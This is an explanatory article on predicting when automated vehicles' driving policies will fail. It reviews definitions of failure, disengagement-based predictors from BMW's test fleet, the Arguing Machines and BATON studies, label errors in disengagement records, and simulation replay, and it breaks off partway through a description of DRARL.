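# Predicting when an automated vehicle's driving policy will fail

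## What is a driving failure, and what does predicting one involve?

An automated vehicle's driving policy is the software that turns sensor input and a route into a planned trajectory or into steering and speed commands. Policies make mistakes, some of which lead to collisions. A separate model, called a failure predictor, runs alongside the policy and estimates the probability that the policy will fail within the next few seconds. An early enough warning could give a person time to take the wheel, or give the car time to switch to a simpler controller or stop.

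Hecker, Dai and Van Gool believed that their 2018 paper, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, was the first attempt to predict the failures of automated driving models. Researchers have since trained predictors on records from test fleets, camera images from simulators and the internal activations of neural networks. They define "failure" differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

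### The driving software and its supervisor

A modular stack divides driving between separate parts. Perception software finds lanes, cars and pedestrians, and prediction software estimates where other road users will go. A planner then chooses a trajectory, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can test each part alone, which makes faults fairly easy to trace. The weak point is the interfaces between parts. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may do well on detection scores that have little bearing on planning.

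An end-to-end policy is a driving system trained as one network, from sensor input to trajectory or control. Early versions mapped a camera image directly to a steering angle. Current ones still have components for intermediate tasks. UniAD (2023), for example, detects objects, maps the road and forecasts motion, but its designers organised all these tasks around the final plan. When such a network drives badly, it can be hard to tell which part caused the error.

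A driving failure is a system-level failure, in which the car can no longer drive safely. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with the carmaker BMW, separates system-level failures from component-level failures, such as a misclassified object. If a vision model labels a patch of hedge as wall, that is a component-level failure, but the car may still drive past the hedge without trouble.

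How a warning can be used depends on who supervises the car. The engineering body SAE International defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and the human is still the driver. In a handout, the education campaign PAVE (2026) tells drivers to supervise such features constantly. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

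SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. The feature's design determines the human's role regardless of what the human does, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. A failure predictor at Level 2 therefore backs up a person who should already be watching. At Level 3 it could trigger the request to take over driving that the person relies on, and at Level 4 there may be nobody in the car to warn.

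### Events that count as failure

A crash is the clearest driving failure, but it comes late, since the car was probably driving unsafely for some time before the impact, as Kuhn notes. Crashes are rare in supervised road tests because safety drivers step in, so researchers who need many crashes use simulation. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) collected 765 collisions and departures from the road in a simulator that registers any contact between the car and something other than the road surface.

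Some studies count leaving the road or the lane as a failure, whether or not the car hits anything. Others also count breaches of traffic rules. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a monitor that reads a policy's internal representations, counts collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and deviations from the assigned route.

Test fleets supply another event, the disengagement, in which automated driving is switched off during a drive. An automatic disengagement happens when the car's safety system detects that a requirement is no longer met, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a minimum quality of sensor data. A manual disengagement happens when the safety driver judges the situation unsafe and takes control. Kuhn treats both as system-level failures but concedes that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash, so the label is noisy.

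The last definition counts disagreement with a human driver as failure, even when nothing dangerous happens. Hecker and colleagues compared the speed and steering-wheel angle that their driving model proposed with those in recordings of human driving. If either differed by more than a threshold, the moment counted as a failure. They tried three pairs of thresholds: 2 km/h and 5 degrees, 3 km/h and 7 degrees, and 5 km/h and 10 degrees. By the strictest pair, a model that proposes 33 km/h where the human drove 30 has failed. This method yields many failures without putting anyone at risk, but some are artefacts. The model often "failed" at intersections, partly because it had no route to show which way the human meant to turn.

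Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a street with one lane each way and a solid line between them. The policy slows the vehicle to 25 km/h, steers it across the line and past the van, and returns it to its lane without hitting anything.

- By the crash definition, the drive was a success.
- Stocco and Calzana's simulator would register nothing either, because the car stayed on the road surface. A test that counted every departure from the lane would record a failure.
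- Crossing the line may well break a traffic rule, but it is not among the violations that Liang and colleagues count.
- If a nervous safety driver grabs the wheel at the line, the drive goes into the log as a manual disengagement. With a calmer driver it does not.
- If the human driver in a recording of the same scene waited behind the van, the policy's 25 km/h is five times Hecker and colleagues' loosest speed threshold away from the human's zero, and the moment is a failure.

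A predictor learns to forecast whichever of these labels it is trained on, so one that forecasts disengagements well has learned something about both danger and when safety drivers lose patience.

### The prediction task

For a fixed window of W seconds, the label y(t) is 1 if a failure occurs between times t and t + W, and 0 otherwise. The predictor computes a risk score at time t using only information available up to then, and it issues a warning when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

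The choice of W varies widely. Liang and colleagues and Hecker and colleagues both use two seconds. Kuhn labels only the ten seconds before each disengagement, because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time and the obstacle that caused the disengagement could still be far away. Stocco and Calzana set a harder task by reserving about the last four seconds before a failure for the reaction and crediting a warning only if it falls in the three seconds before that. Their label is 1, roughly, when a failure occurs between t + 4 and t + 7.

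One task similar to failure prediction is detecting an error already under way, which leaves no time to act. The formal label does not fully separate the two, because y(t) also equals 1 when a failure occurs at exactly time t. Liang and colleagues include the moment of failure when they score single frames, but they count a failure as caught only if their monitor gave a warning before it.

Detecting unusual scenes is also a different task from predicting failures. A policy may drive well in its first snowfall and then misjudge an ordinary left turn. Kuhn lists several causes of failure, and unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD), is only one of them. A model can also be too weak, or have too little training, for scenes it was meant to handle, and no model can handle some inputs, such as the view through a lens covered in raindrops. A novelty detector can't be expected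 to flag a familiar scene that the policy handles badly.

A failure label applies to a particular policy in a particular scene, so y(t) may differ between two policies driving behind the same van. Forecasting what other road users will do is part of driving, and a good forecast does not show whether the policy will respond well to it. Some researchers have trained networks on dashcam videos to anticipate accidents, but those networks look for crashes among the vehicles in view.

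### Learning from failures or from normal driving

The direct way to build a predictor is to record a policy's failures, cut out the seconds before each one, add stretches of uneventful driving, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The cost lies in gathering the failures. Six months of BMW test drives around Munich gave Kuhn 2,549 disengagements, to which he added the same number of normal ten-second sequences, for about 14 hours of data in all. The labels themselves cost almost nothing, because the safety drivers had to be in the cars anyway. (Half of this data set consists of failures, and real roads are nothing like that, which matters for precision.)

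A policy makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so its errors in training are a poor guide to how it will fail on new data. Hecker and colleagues therefore split about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first, recorded its errors on the second to train the failure predictor, and tested both models on the third.

The other approach needs no examples of failures for training. Stocco and Calzana's predictor learned what normal driving looks like from 124,638 camera images taken on three simulated tracks. On a later drive, it raises an alarm when the images differ too much from that norm. They argue for this approach because unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time. If engineers had examples of such conditions, they would use them to train a better driving policy.

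That argument is sound, but its generality depends on the assumption that the policy fails where the images look unfamiliar. Researchers still need failures to test this assumption. Stocco and Calzana produced theirs by adding darkness, rain, snow and fog to the simulator, all of which change how the images look. A predictor trained on recorded failures can in principle predict failures in familiar scenes too, but it is limited by the failures in its training set and the policy that produced them.

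### Scoring a predictor

The table shows ten time windows from one invented drive, with one risk score per second. The car crashes at second 11 and W is 3 seconds, so the windows at seconds 8, 9 and 10 are labeled 1. The predictor warns when its score is 0.6 or higher.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
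| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe windows that the predictor flags, here one of seven, or 14%. Frame recall is the share of windows it should have flagged that it did flag, here two of three. Event recall is the share of failures it caught, here one of one. Precision is the share of warnings that a failure follows within W seconds, here two of three. Lead time is the time from the first valid warning, at second 9, to the crash, here 2 seconds.

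The warning at second 4 counts as false even though a crash followed. If W is set to 7 seconds, the warning counts as correct, so the false positive rate drops to zero and the lead time rises to 7 seconds, although the predictor has not changed. Frame recall, however, falls to three of seven.

These figures all depend on the threshold of 0.6. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-failure window has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The pre-failure window scores higher in 19 of the table's 21 such pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall. As the threshold is lowered to include each pre-failure window in turn, precision is 1, 1 and 3/5, for an average of 0.87. Guessing would give about 0.3 here, the share of windows that precede a failure, and far less in ordinary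 driving, where failures are rarer.

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can move in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that estimates risk from a network's internal activations, on a policy called DriveTransformer. When they lengthened the scoring window from one second to three, which made more frames count as positive, the same probe's ROC-AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.803 while its PR-AUC rose from 0.176 to 0.315.

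Papers also measure false positive rates in different units. Stocco and Calzana use windows of about three seconds and ignore repeat alarms that directly follow a false one, whereas Liang and colleagues count single frames. Average lead time depends on whether it includes missed failures. If one drive crashes 2 seconds after a warning and another crashes with no warning, the mean lead time is 2 seconds over the failures caught, but 1 second if the miss counts as zero. Liang and colleagues count misses as zero.

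### Closed loop and open loop

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect its next inputs. In an open-loop test, researchers compare its plans with a recording of a human driver, and the plans have no effect on the recording. If a policy steers slightly too far to the right in an open-loop test, the next camera image still comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error never grows. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from a car that is a little nearer the kerb, perhaps in a position that rarely occurs in the training data, and small errors can add up to a collision.

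Guan and colleagues give further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores penalise a safe path that differs from the human's, and closed-loop results vary with the controller, the simulator's dynamics and chance events in the traffic. The deviations that Hecker and colleagues count are open-loop failures, while simulated crashes and test-fleet disengagements come from closed-loop driving.

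Failure predictors are often tested without their warnings affecting the drive. Stocco and Calzana scored their alarms on recorded images after the drives, and Kuhn tested on stored sequences from the BMW fleet. These tests can show that a warning came before a failure, but finding out whether it would have prevented the failure requires an experiment in which the warning reaches a driver or a controller.

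Much of the simulator work uses CARLA, in which a policy follows routes through interactive traffic. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA. Liang and colleagues use its 220 routes, which cover several towns and kinds of weather. nuScenes is a collection of real drives recorded with cameras, radar and laser scanners. Researchers commonly use it to test planners in open loop.

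## How well do predictors learn from the disengagements of test fleets?

The most detailed experiments with predictors trained on disengagements used recordings from BMW's fleet. The best predictor flagged over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead and under 15% of the samples from uneventful driving. It is unclear how well this result generalizes, because all the recordings come from one fleet in and around one city, and a 2026 benchmark of takeovers in ordinary drivers' cars found almost no sign of a takeover a second or more before the driver acted.

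### Disagreement with a second steering network

One early predictor needed no recorded failures for training. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired Tesla's first-generation Autopilot, whose inner workings they could not see, with their own steering network. The system raised an alarm when the two steering angles differed by too much.

The method relies on two good systems making different mistakes. Fridman and colleagues first tried it on photographs, with two image-recognition networks that gave different answers for 23.3% of the images in a standard test set. A person who checked only those images would have found 57.6% of the supervised network's errors.

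For the driving experiment, the researchers had 420 hours of recordings from 16 Teslas, all with Autopilot controlling both steering and speed. The recordings included 6,500 disengagements, or about one every four minutes. The second network learned to reproduce the steering angle from a front camera. Its input was three images covering the past second, each the difference between two frames a third of a second apart. This gave a smaller steering error than a single colour frame. Because cars mostly drive straight, they discarded most of the straight driving, which left about 100,000 frames for training.

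The alarm follows a simple rule:

1. Limit both steering angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees and divide them by 10.
2. Over one second of video (30 frames), add up the differences between the two angles.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The threshold with the lowest error was 10. A steady difference of about 3.3 degrees for one second is enough to reach it.

At this threshold, the false accept rate (alarms without a disengagement) and the false reject rate (disengagements without an alarm) averaged 0.096. Fridman and colleagues report this as 90.4% accuracy at predicting, from one second of driving, whether a disengagement will follow within five seconds. In their abstract, they instead say the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. The safer reading is the one in the results section, where the figure comes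 from an average error over disengagements of every kind.

Even so, 90.4% is probably too favourable as a measure of advance warning. Half the test windows came from ordinary driving and half from "disengagement periods", which run from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it. Some windows counted as successful predictions may therefore have been recorded when a person was already steering. The driver could also have affected the windows just before the disengagement. In the version built into a Tesla Model S, the "Autopilot" angle was the car's current steering angle, read from its data network. If the recordings used the same signal, a driver who pulled the wheel away from Autopilot's course would have created the disagreement that set off the alarm. The paper doesn't break the accuracy down by time to the disengagement, so readers can't tell how many of the correct predictions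 came early enough to be useful.

The balance of the test also matters, because disengagement periods make up half of the test windows but would make up less than 3% of the 420 hours.

The version in the Model S showed its warnings on a large screen, less than 200 milliseconds after the camera recorded the scene. Fridman and colleagues say it helped warn the driver several times during an evening rush hour, but give no count of hits, misses or false alarms.

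### BMW's recordings

Christopher Kuhn, Markus Hofbauer, Goran Petrovic and Eckehard Steinbach, of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW, trained their predictors on the disengagements. They call this introspection, meaning that a model learns from the recorded failures of the system it supervises. This approach treats the car as a black box.

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of BMW data on the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected. They reported predicting failures up to seven seconds ahead with over 80% accuracy. Later that year, they added camera images in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2020). In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021), they turned to the car's planned paths. Kuhn's thesis brings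 all three inputs together and gives the fullest account.

Its main data set, described earlier, contains ten-second sequences from 2,549 disengagements and the same number from undisturbed driving. The drives covered city streets, highways, intersections and construction sites, by day and night, in sun, rain, fog and snow. The cars recorded data ten times a second, so each sequence has 100 time steps.

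Kuhn cut every sequence into overlapping three-second samples, starting 0.1 seconds apart. All samples from a sequence that ends in a disengagement are labeled "failure", including the earliest, which ends seven seconds before the disengagement. The model based on vehicle motion classified 78.2% of the three-second samples correctly, compared with 69.5% to 74.2% for samples of one, two, four and five seconds. He compared the lengths on the test sequences and used the best one in all later experiments, which may slightly inflate the results.

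When a predictor produces ten scores a second, a bump in the road will sometimes make the score jump. Kuhn smoothed the output with a moving-average filter, which replaces each score with the average of the last 30. This raised the motion model's ROC-AUC from 0.826 to 0.846. Smoothing also delays the response. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes about a second and a half to pass 0.5.

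Part of that delay does not appear in the tests, because the first sample in a stored sequence has no earlier scores to dilute its own. On a moving car, the filter would still hold scores from the previous three seconds, when the predictor may not have detected a problem.

### Motion, images and planned paths

The simplest model uses five measurements of the vehicle's state: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and angular speed (how fast the car is turning). It feeds these into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Kuhn uses so little information on the grounds that very different problems on the road tend to cause the same abrupt braking and steering. Leaving out any one measurement and retraining the model lowered accuracy by between 2.7% and 4.3%, with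 the largest drop for angular speed.

For the camera model, Kuhn adapted the difference images from *Arguing Machines*. He took the current frame and the frames from one, two and three seconds earlier, converted them to greyscale and subtracted each from the next. The three differences became the red, green and blue channels of one image. Unchanging parts of the road mostly vanish, and moving objects stand out. In one example, a car cuts in from the right at an intersection. It appears as a pale patch in one channel and blocks the road in the next.

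ResNet50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, then classified the picture. It had already learned general visual features from more than a million ordinary photographs, and Kuhn retrained only its last ten layers. If all 50 had been retrained on so few failures, the network could easily have memorised them.

The last input is the planned trajectory. Ten times a second, BMW's software planned a 30-point path for the next three seconds. An obstacle some way ahead can make these plans swing from left to right while the car still drives straight, so the plans might reveal a problem before the car's motion does. In one failure sequence from the thesis, the software plans a move into the lane to the left, but the car doesn't get there. The planned turns get sharper until the last plan brings the car to a halt and the safety driver takes over.

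Another LSTM took 30 successive planned trajectories at a time as input. Kuhn rotated the trajectories to a common heading so that the model could not learn to associate failures with a compass direction, such as north. Some of the original recordings lacked planned trajectories, so he added a month of driving. The resulting dataset was slightly different and contained 2,624 disengagements.

Kuhn combined the models by averaging their failure probabilities with equal weights, a method known as late fusion. Using another classifier to set the weights brought no significant gain.

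### The results

The first four rows of the table come from the same 510 test sequences, half of which end in a disengagement. The other rows come from the later data set, on which Kuhn retrained the motion and image models. Accuracy is the share of correct classifications, averaged over the time steps of both kinds of sequence.

| Predictor | Disengagements in data set | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
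| Arguing machines | 2,549 | 56.6% | 0.578 |
| Ensemble variance | 2,549 | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| Vehicle state | 2,549 | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| Camera images | 2,549 | 83.6% | 0.917 |
| Vehicle state | 2,624 | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned trajectories | 2,624 | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 2,624 | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| State and trajectories | 2,624 | 81.1% | 0.883 |
| State and images | 2,624 | 88.2% | 0.953 |
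| Images and trajectories | 2,624 | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| All three | 2,624 | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Most of the predictor's performance comes from the camera. Adding either of the other inputs raises ROC-AUC to about 0.95, and adding both makes almost no further difference. The full combination takes 69 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for ten predictions a second.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The test set is a tenth of the 2,624 disengagements, or about 260 failures, so chance alone can move a figure such as 86% by about four points either way.

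The thesis and the journal paper give similar figures for different predictors. In the thesis, the fusion of all three inputs detects over 86% of failures seven seconds in advance, with a false positive rate below 15%, counted in samples. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022 in print) covers only vehicle state and camera images. Its abstract gives an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead and a false positive rate of 20%, but doesn't specify the unit counted. Neither predictor could have been tested earlier than seven seconds before a failure, because the first sample takes up the first three seconds of each sequence.

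### Why the two baselines did badly

Kuhn tested two older approaches on the BMW recordings for comparison. One was Fridman and colleagues' method, which they had reported to be 90.4% accurate. On the BMW recordings its accuracy was 56.6%, not much better than a coin toss.

Several differences could explain the fall. The roads are a more likely cause than the amount of training data. Much of BMW's driving took place in a city, and a steering network that isn't given the route will often disagree with the car at intersections, as Hecker and colleagues' model did with human drivers. Kuhn's steering network learned from less than six hours of driving, while the original could draw on 420 hours, but he reports similar steering errors for the two (1.2 and 1.1), so this difference may not matter much. Kuhn's sequences also stop at the disengagement, so his test leaves out the second after it.

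The other baseline was an ensemble of five copies of the steering network, each trained from a different starting point. The more their steering angles varied, the higher the risk score. The ensemble reached a ROC-AUC of 0.635 and improved as the disengagement approached, but seven seconds ahead it was no better than guessing.

As Kuhn points out, neither baseline learned from recorded failures, whereas his own models learned from about 2,000 failures of the same system they were used to assess. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of such recordings than of the best design for a predictor. Kuhn lists the need for these recordings as a limitation of the approach, since a company with few test cars would struggle to collect enough.

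### What the models learned

On average, BMW's cars began to brake harder about six seconds before a disengagement, and their speed dropped noticeably in the last three. The motion model learned to associate slow driving with failure. When it raised a false alarm, the car was going about half as fast, on average, as in the undisturbed driving it classified correctly. The car was going more than 50% faster in the failures it missed than in those it caught. Such a model is prone to false alarms in slow traffic and to misses at high speed, where a crash does the most harm.

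The model also had trouble with left turns, where most of its false alarms and most of its missed failures occurred. Germany drives on the right, so a left turn there usually means crossing oncoming traffic. A car that waits, creeps forward and then turns moves in much the same way whether or not the safety driver is about to step in.

Using images did not remove the dependence on speed. The faster a car drives, the more one frame differs from the next, so a difference image contains a rough measure of speed. ResNet50's errors also varied with speed, and it tended to classify scenes with a lot of steering as safe. Kuhn made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced its decisions. In the four scenes he shows, these were mainly traffic lights, cars ahead and empty road. These cues are plausible, but the model classified all four scenes correctly, and it may have relied on less sensible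 cues in others.

Kuhn trained a simple classifier on only the length and curvature of a single planned trajectory, and it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.719, so part of the task is easy. Each plan covers three seconds, so its length measures planned speed. A slow, winding plan is therefore a fair sign of trouble by itself. By Kuhn's measure, average curvature stayed near 25 degrees in undisturbed driving and was above 45 in the last four seconds before a disengagement. An LSTM given the same two numbers over time scored 0.779, and one given the full plans scored 0.872.

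The model that used planned trajectories was more accurate until about three seconds before a disengagement. After that, the model that used vehicle motion was slightly more accurate, because the car was by then following the problematic plans.

The models may be recognising difficult places rather than predicting failures. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* describes the image model as good at detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". The undisturbed sequences were a random sample of driving, most of which is easy, so a classifier could do well by telling busy intersections from open road, even if it could not predict which crossing of an intersection would end in a disengagement. The timing of the results fits this explanation. The image model already detected over 82% of failures seven seconds ahead, when a car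 at 50 km/h is still almost 100 metres from the spot. At that distance, the camera may show little more than the kind of place the car is approaching.

One way to test whether the predictor detects upcoming disengagements or only difficult places would be to compare each disengagement with uneventful passes through the same intersection. The thesis does not include this test. A detector of difficult places could still be useful, for example to make a driver pay attention, but it would give the same warning on every pass.

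Kuhn also pooled automatic and manual disengagements, so the overall score can't show how well the predictor does on the manual ones. He considers those more critical, because the car would have carried on if the safety driver had not intervened. The automatic ones follow fixed rules, so they may be easier to predict. He leaves separate predictions for future work.

When all three models vote, the remaining errors show no clear pattern in speed or steering. Kuhn expects some failures to remain unpredictable. For example, if a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, the scene a few seconds earlier may show only that pedestrians are likely there.

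### The same roads in training and testing

Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The test set consists of whole sequences, so samples from a single disengagement should not be split between the test set and the other sets. He does not report separating the sets by route, day or vehicle.

BMW's cars drove around Munich for months and probably passed the same places many times. If a car disengaged at one construction site on Monday and again on Thursday, one recording could be in the training set and the other in the test set. An image model could then do well by recognising the site. The results show how well the predictors work for this fleet on these roads, but not how well they would work in another city.

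Remembering places could help in some cases, such as when a fleet serves only one city. In TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a press release about the project, Steinbach describes a safety function that "knows when and where the cars have weaknesses". The release also proposes storing the data centrally, so that every car can benefit from disengagements recorded anywhere in the fleet. But to show that such a system had learned general signs of failure, researchers would need to test it on roads absent from its training data.

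### Fleet data since 2022

Little comparable work has been published since then. BMW's recordings are private, and Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no public data on autonomous vehicle disengagements existed. Other companies with large test fleets may well train predictors on their own disengagements, but they do not appear to have published comparable results.

California requires companies to report disengagements and has compiled the reports, which contain written descriptions, since 2014. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used language processing to group the 2023 reports by cause. These groups can show developers where their systems are weak, but a predictor has to learn from what the car measured in the seconds before a disengagement.

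*DRARL* (2025) uses recorded disengagements to improve the driving policy rather than to predict its failures. Its method identifies which nearby road users led to a disengagement, rebuilds the scene in simulation and trains the policy on it. If no road user explains the disengagement, the method classes it as "casual" and discards it. The BMW studies kept any such cases as failures.

The newest public data come from ordinary drivers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses ADAS-TO, a set of video clips and vehicle signals recorded around takeovers. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related data set to test prediction more directly. Its recordings come from volunteers whose cars carry a windscreen-mounted device made by comma.ai. Most of them used comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, for steering, together with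 the car's own adaptive cruise control. The benchmark covers 162 hours, 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers, and no driver appears in both the training and the test set.

Wang and colleagues distinguish detecting the onset of a takeover from anticipating one. In onset detection, the model receives data on the driver's use of the brake, accelerator and steering wheel, so it can score well by detecting that a takeover has begun. In anticipation, the model works without those signals, and every pre-takeover window ends at least one second before the driver starts to act.

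The models did much better at onset detection than at anticipation. With a three-second horizon, the best model for onset detection had a PR-AUC of 0.514, compared with 0.120 for guessing. The best model for anticipation reached 0.070, compared with 0.035 for guessing. At a setting that allowed one false alarm per hour, the anticipation models caught at most 2% of takeovers. Longer recordings of up to a minute and features from a large video model did not help much. The test set for anticipation has only 92 takeovers, but a second set with 160 gave similar results.

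If drivers' own movements explain nearly all of the success in onset detection, they may also explain part of Fridman and colleagues' older result of 90.4%, since the windows used there run up to the disengagement and past it. They could also account for some of the improvement in Kuhn's motion model in the final second or so before a disengagement. They can hardly explain his results at seven seconds, because a safety driver would not normally have begun to brake or steer by then.

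The balanced test set can't fully explain the gap between BMW's results and BATON's. Suppose a predictor caught 86% of pre-takeover windows and flagged 15% of the others, as in Kuhn's thesis. At BATON's base rate, about 17% of its warnings would be correct. That is low, but it is more than twice the best anticipation model's precision of 0.070, averaged across all levels of recall.

Some of the gap probably comes from differences in why drivers took over. BMW's safety drivers intervened for safety, but an ordinary driver may also take over to leave the highway or because they feel like driving, and the car's behaviour would not show that beforehand. Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers in BATON. The strict separation of drivers also makes BATON harder, because a new driver almost always means a new car. BATON's models lacked full planned trajectories, although in Kuhn's experiments models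 using images and vehicle motion did nearly as well without them. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require testing both methods on the same recordings.

Wang and colleagues also evaluated a predictor that already runs in customers' cars. Openpilot's driving model estimates the probability of its own disengagement at five time horizons, and the researchers recovered these estimates from the logs of 26 routes. In onset detection, the estimates had a PR-AUC of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for the researchers' own model on the same data. Their model's lead may be exaggerated, because only five of the 26 routes belong to the test set, and the model scored 0.479 on the full test set. The logs contained only nine pre-takeover windows, too few to judge whether openpilot's estimates can anticipate a takeover.

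## What do disengagement records leave out or get wrong?

A failure predictor trained on disengagements learns to treat every takeover as a failure and all other driving as safe. But safety drivers sometimes take over from a car that would have coped, and they sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. After a takeover, nobody sees what the car would have done on its own.

### Errors in the labels

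*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes both false positives and false negatives. The false positives include takeovers by drivers who doubt the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, and takeovers because the ride is uncomfortable. A false negative is a dangerous situation that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that ends well by luck. These terms refer here to wrong labels, whereas a predictor's false positives are wrong warnings.

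The table shows an invented fleet before and after a software update.

| Per 100,000 miles | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the policy | 10 | 5 |
| Dangerous errors that drivers stop | 9 | 3 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 20 | 5 |
| Disengagements in the log | 29 | 8 |
| Dangerous errors absent from the log | 1 | 2 |

With the old software, 20 of the 29 failure labels are false positives, and one dangerous error has no label. Suppose a perfect predictor warned before all ten dangerous errors and at no other time. Scoring it against the log would give an event recall of 31% (9 of 29) and count one of its ten correct warnings as a false alarm. A predictor that had learned what makes safety drivers nervous could score higher than the perfect one.

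Drivers also differ in caution, so the same behaviour by the car can get opposite labels, as with the nervous and calm drivers behind the delivery van. If a cautious driver usually works in one district, a predictor may learn to associate that district with failure.

The time of a takeover is also noisy because drivers react at different speeds. If the failure window covers the two seconds before the takeover, a driver who reacts one second later moves the window by one second, so half of it covers a different part of the drive.

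### Why a falling disengagement rate can mislead

After the update in the table, disengagements fall by 72%, but twice as many dangerous errors go unstopped. Zhao and colleagues argue that something like this could happen in a real fleet. As the software improves, safety drivers are likely to pay less attention and trust the car more, which makes them slower to notice danger and less inclined to believe they need to act. The disengagement rate therefore depends on the drivers as well as the software, and both change over time.

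Zhao and colleagues conclude that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. It also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of risk. A company could lower its rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

They also object to extrapolating the trend. In earlier work, they fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagement data from the robotaxi company Waymo to forecast future disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests, but a long run of improvement does not guarantee that the latest update is an improvement. If an update makes the car more dangerous, the forecast will follow the old trend until new failures contradict it.

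Fatal crashes are also far rarer than disengagements. *DRARL* cites a US average of 47,000 km per disengagement, while one of the safety targets that Zhao and colleagues analyse allows about one fatality per 148 million km. At those rates, there would be roughly 3,000 disengagements for every fatality, so the fatality risk could double without visibly changing the total number of disengagements.

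Zhao and colleagues still see some value in the records, because many disengagements are near misses, which can reveal flaws before they cause an accident. But to use the records as evidence of safety, a company would have to remove the spurious events, add the dangers that drivers missed and assess how well its drivers supervise. Although their argument is about the safety of whole fleets, the same label errors affect any predictor trained on the records.

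### Estimating the missing outcome

Engineers can estimate what would have happened without a takeover by replaying the scene in simulation:

1. Rebuild the road and place the car and other road users where they were just before the takeover.
2. Let the policy keep driving, without the human's intervention.
3. Check whether the car crashes or comes dangerously close to doing so.

If the simulated car drives on safely, the takeover was probably a precaution, and the engineers can change its label from 1 to 0.

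The hard part is deciding how the other road users should move. The simplest choice is to repeat their recorded movements, but after the takeover they were partly reacting to the human driver. Suppose the safety driver braked and a cyclist then crossed in front of the car. In the replay, the cyclist crosses even if the policy does not brake, and the simulator records a collision that a real cyclist might have avoided. The simulator can instead use models of road users that react to the car, but *DRARL* points out that these road users may no longer do whatever led to the disengagement.

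A single replay gives only a yes or no, so estimating a probability requires many replays with small variations. Small probabilities take a lot of computing to estimate. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, ordinary random sampling needs about a million runs to estimate that rate with a typical error of 10% of its true value.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer simulated runs. The method scores each run for safety, for example by the shortest time to a collision, then discards the safest runs and generates new ones from the more dangerous runs that remain. Repeating this reaches the rare failures in stages. If one run in ten passes each of four stages, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

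Norden and colleagues applied the method to openpilot in simulated highway traffic and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles. They used about a hundredth of the simulations that standard sampling would need. The same sampling could start from a recorded takeover, though they did not replay disengagements. The estimate would still depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

### How DRARL infers a reason

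*DRARL*'s designers assume that a policy trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error with rewards, tends to fail when another road user does something the policy has seldom met. The method looks for such behaviour in the seconds before a disengagement:

1. A neural network learns from the policy's training history how road users usually move.
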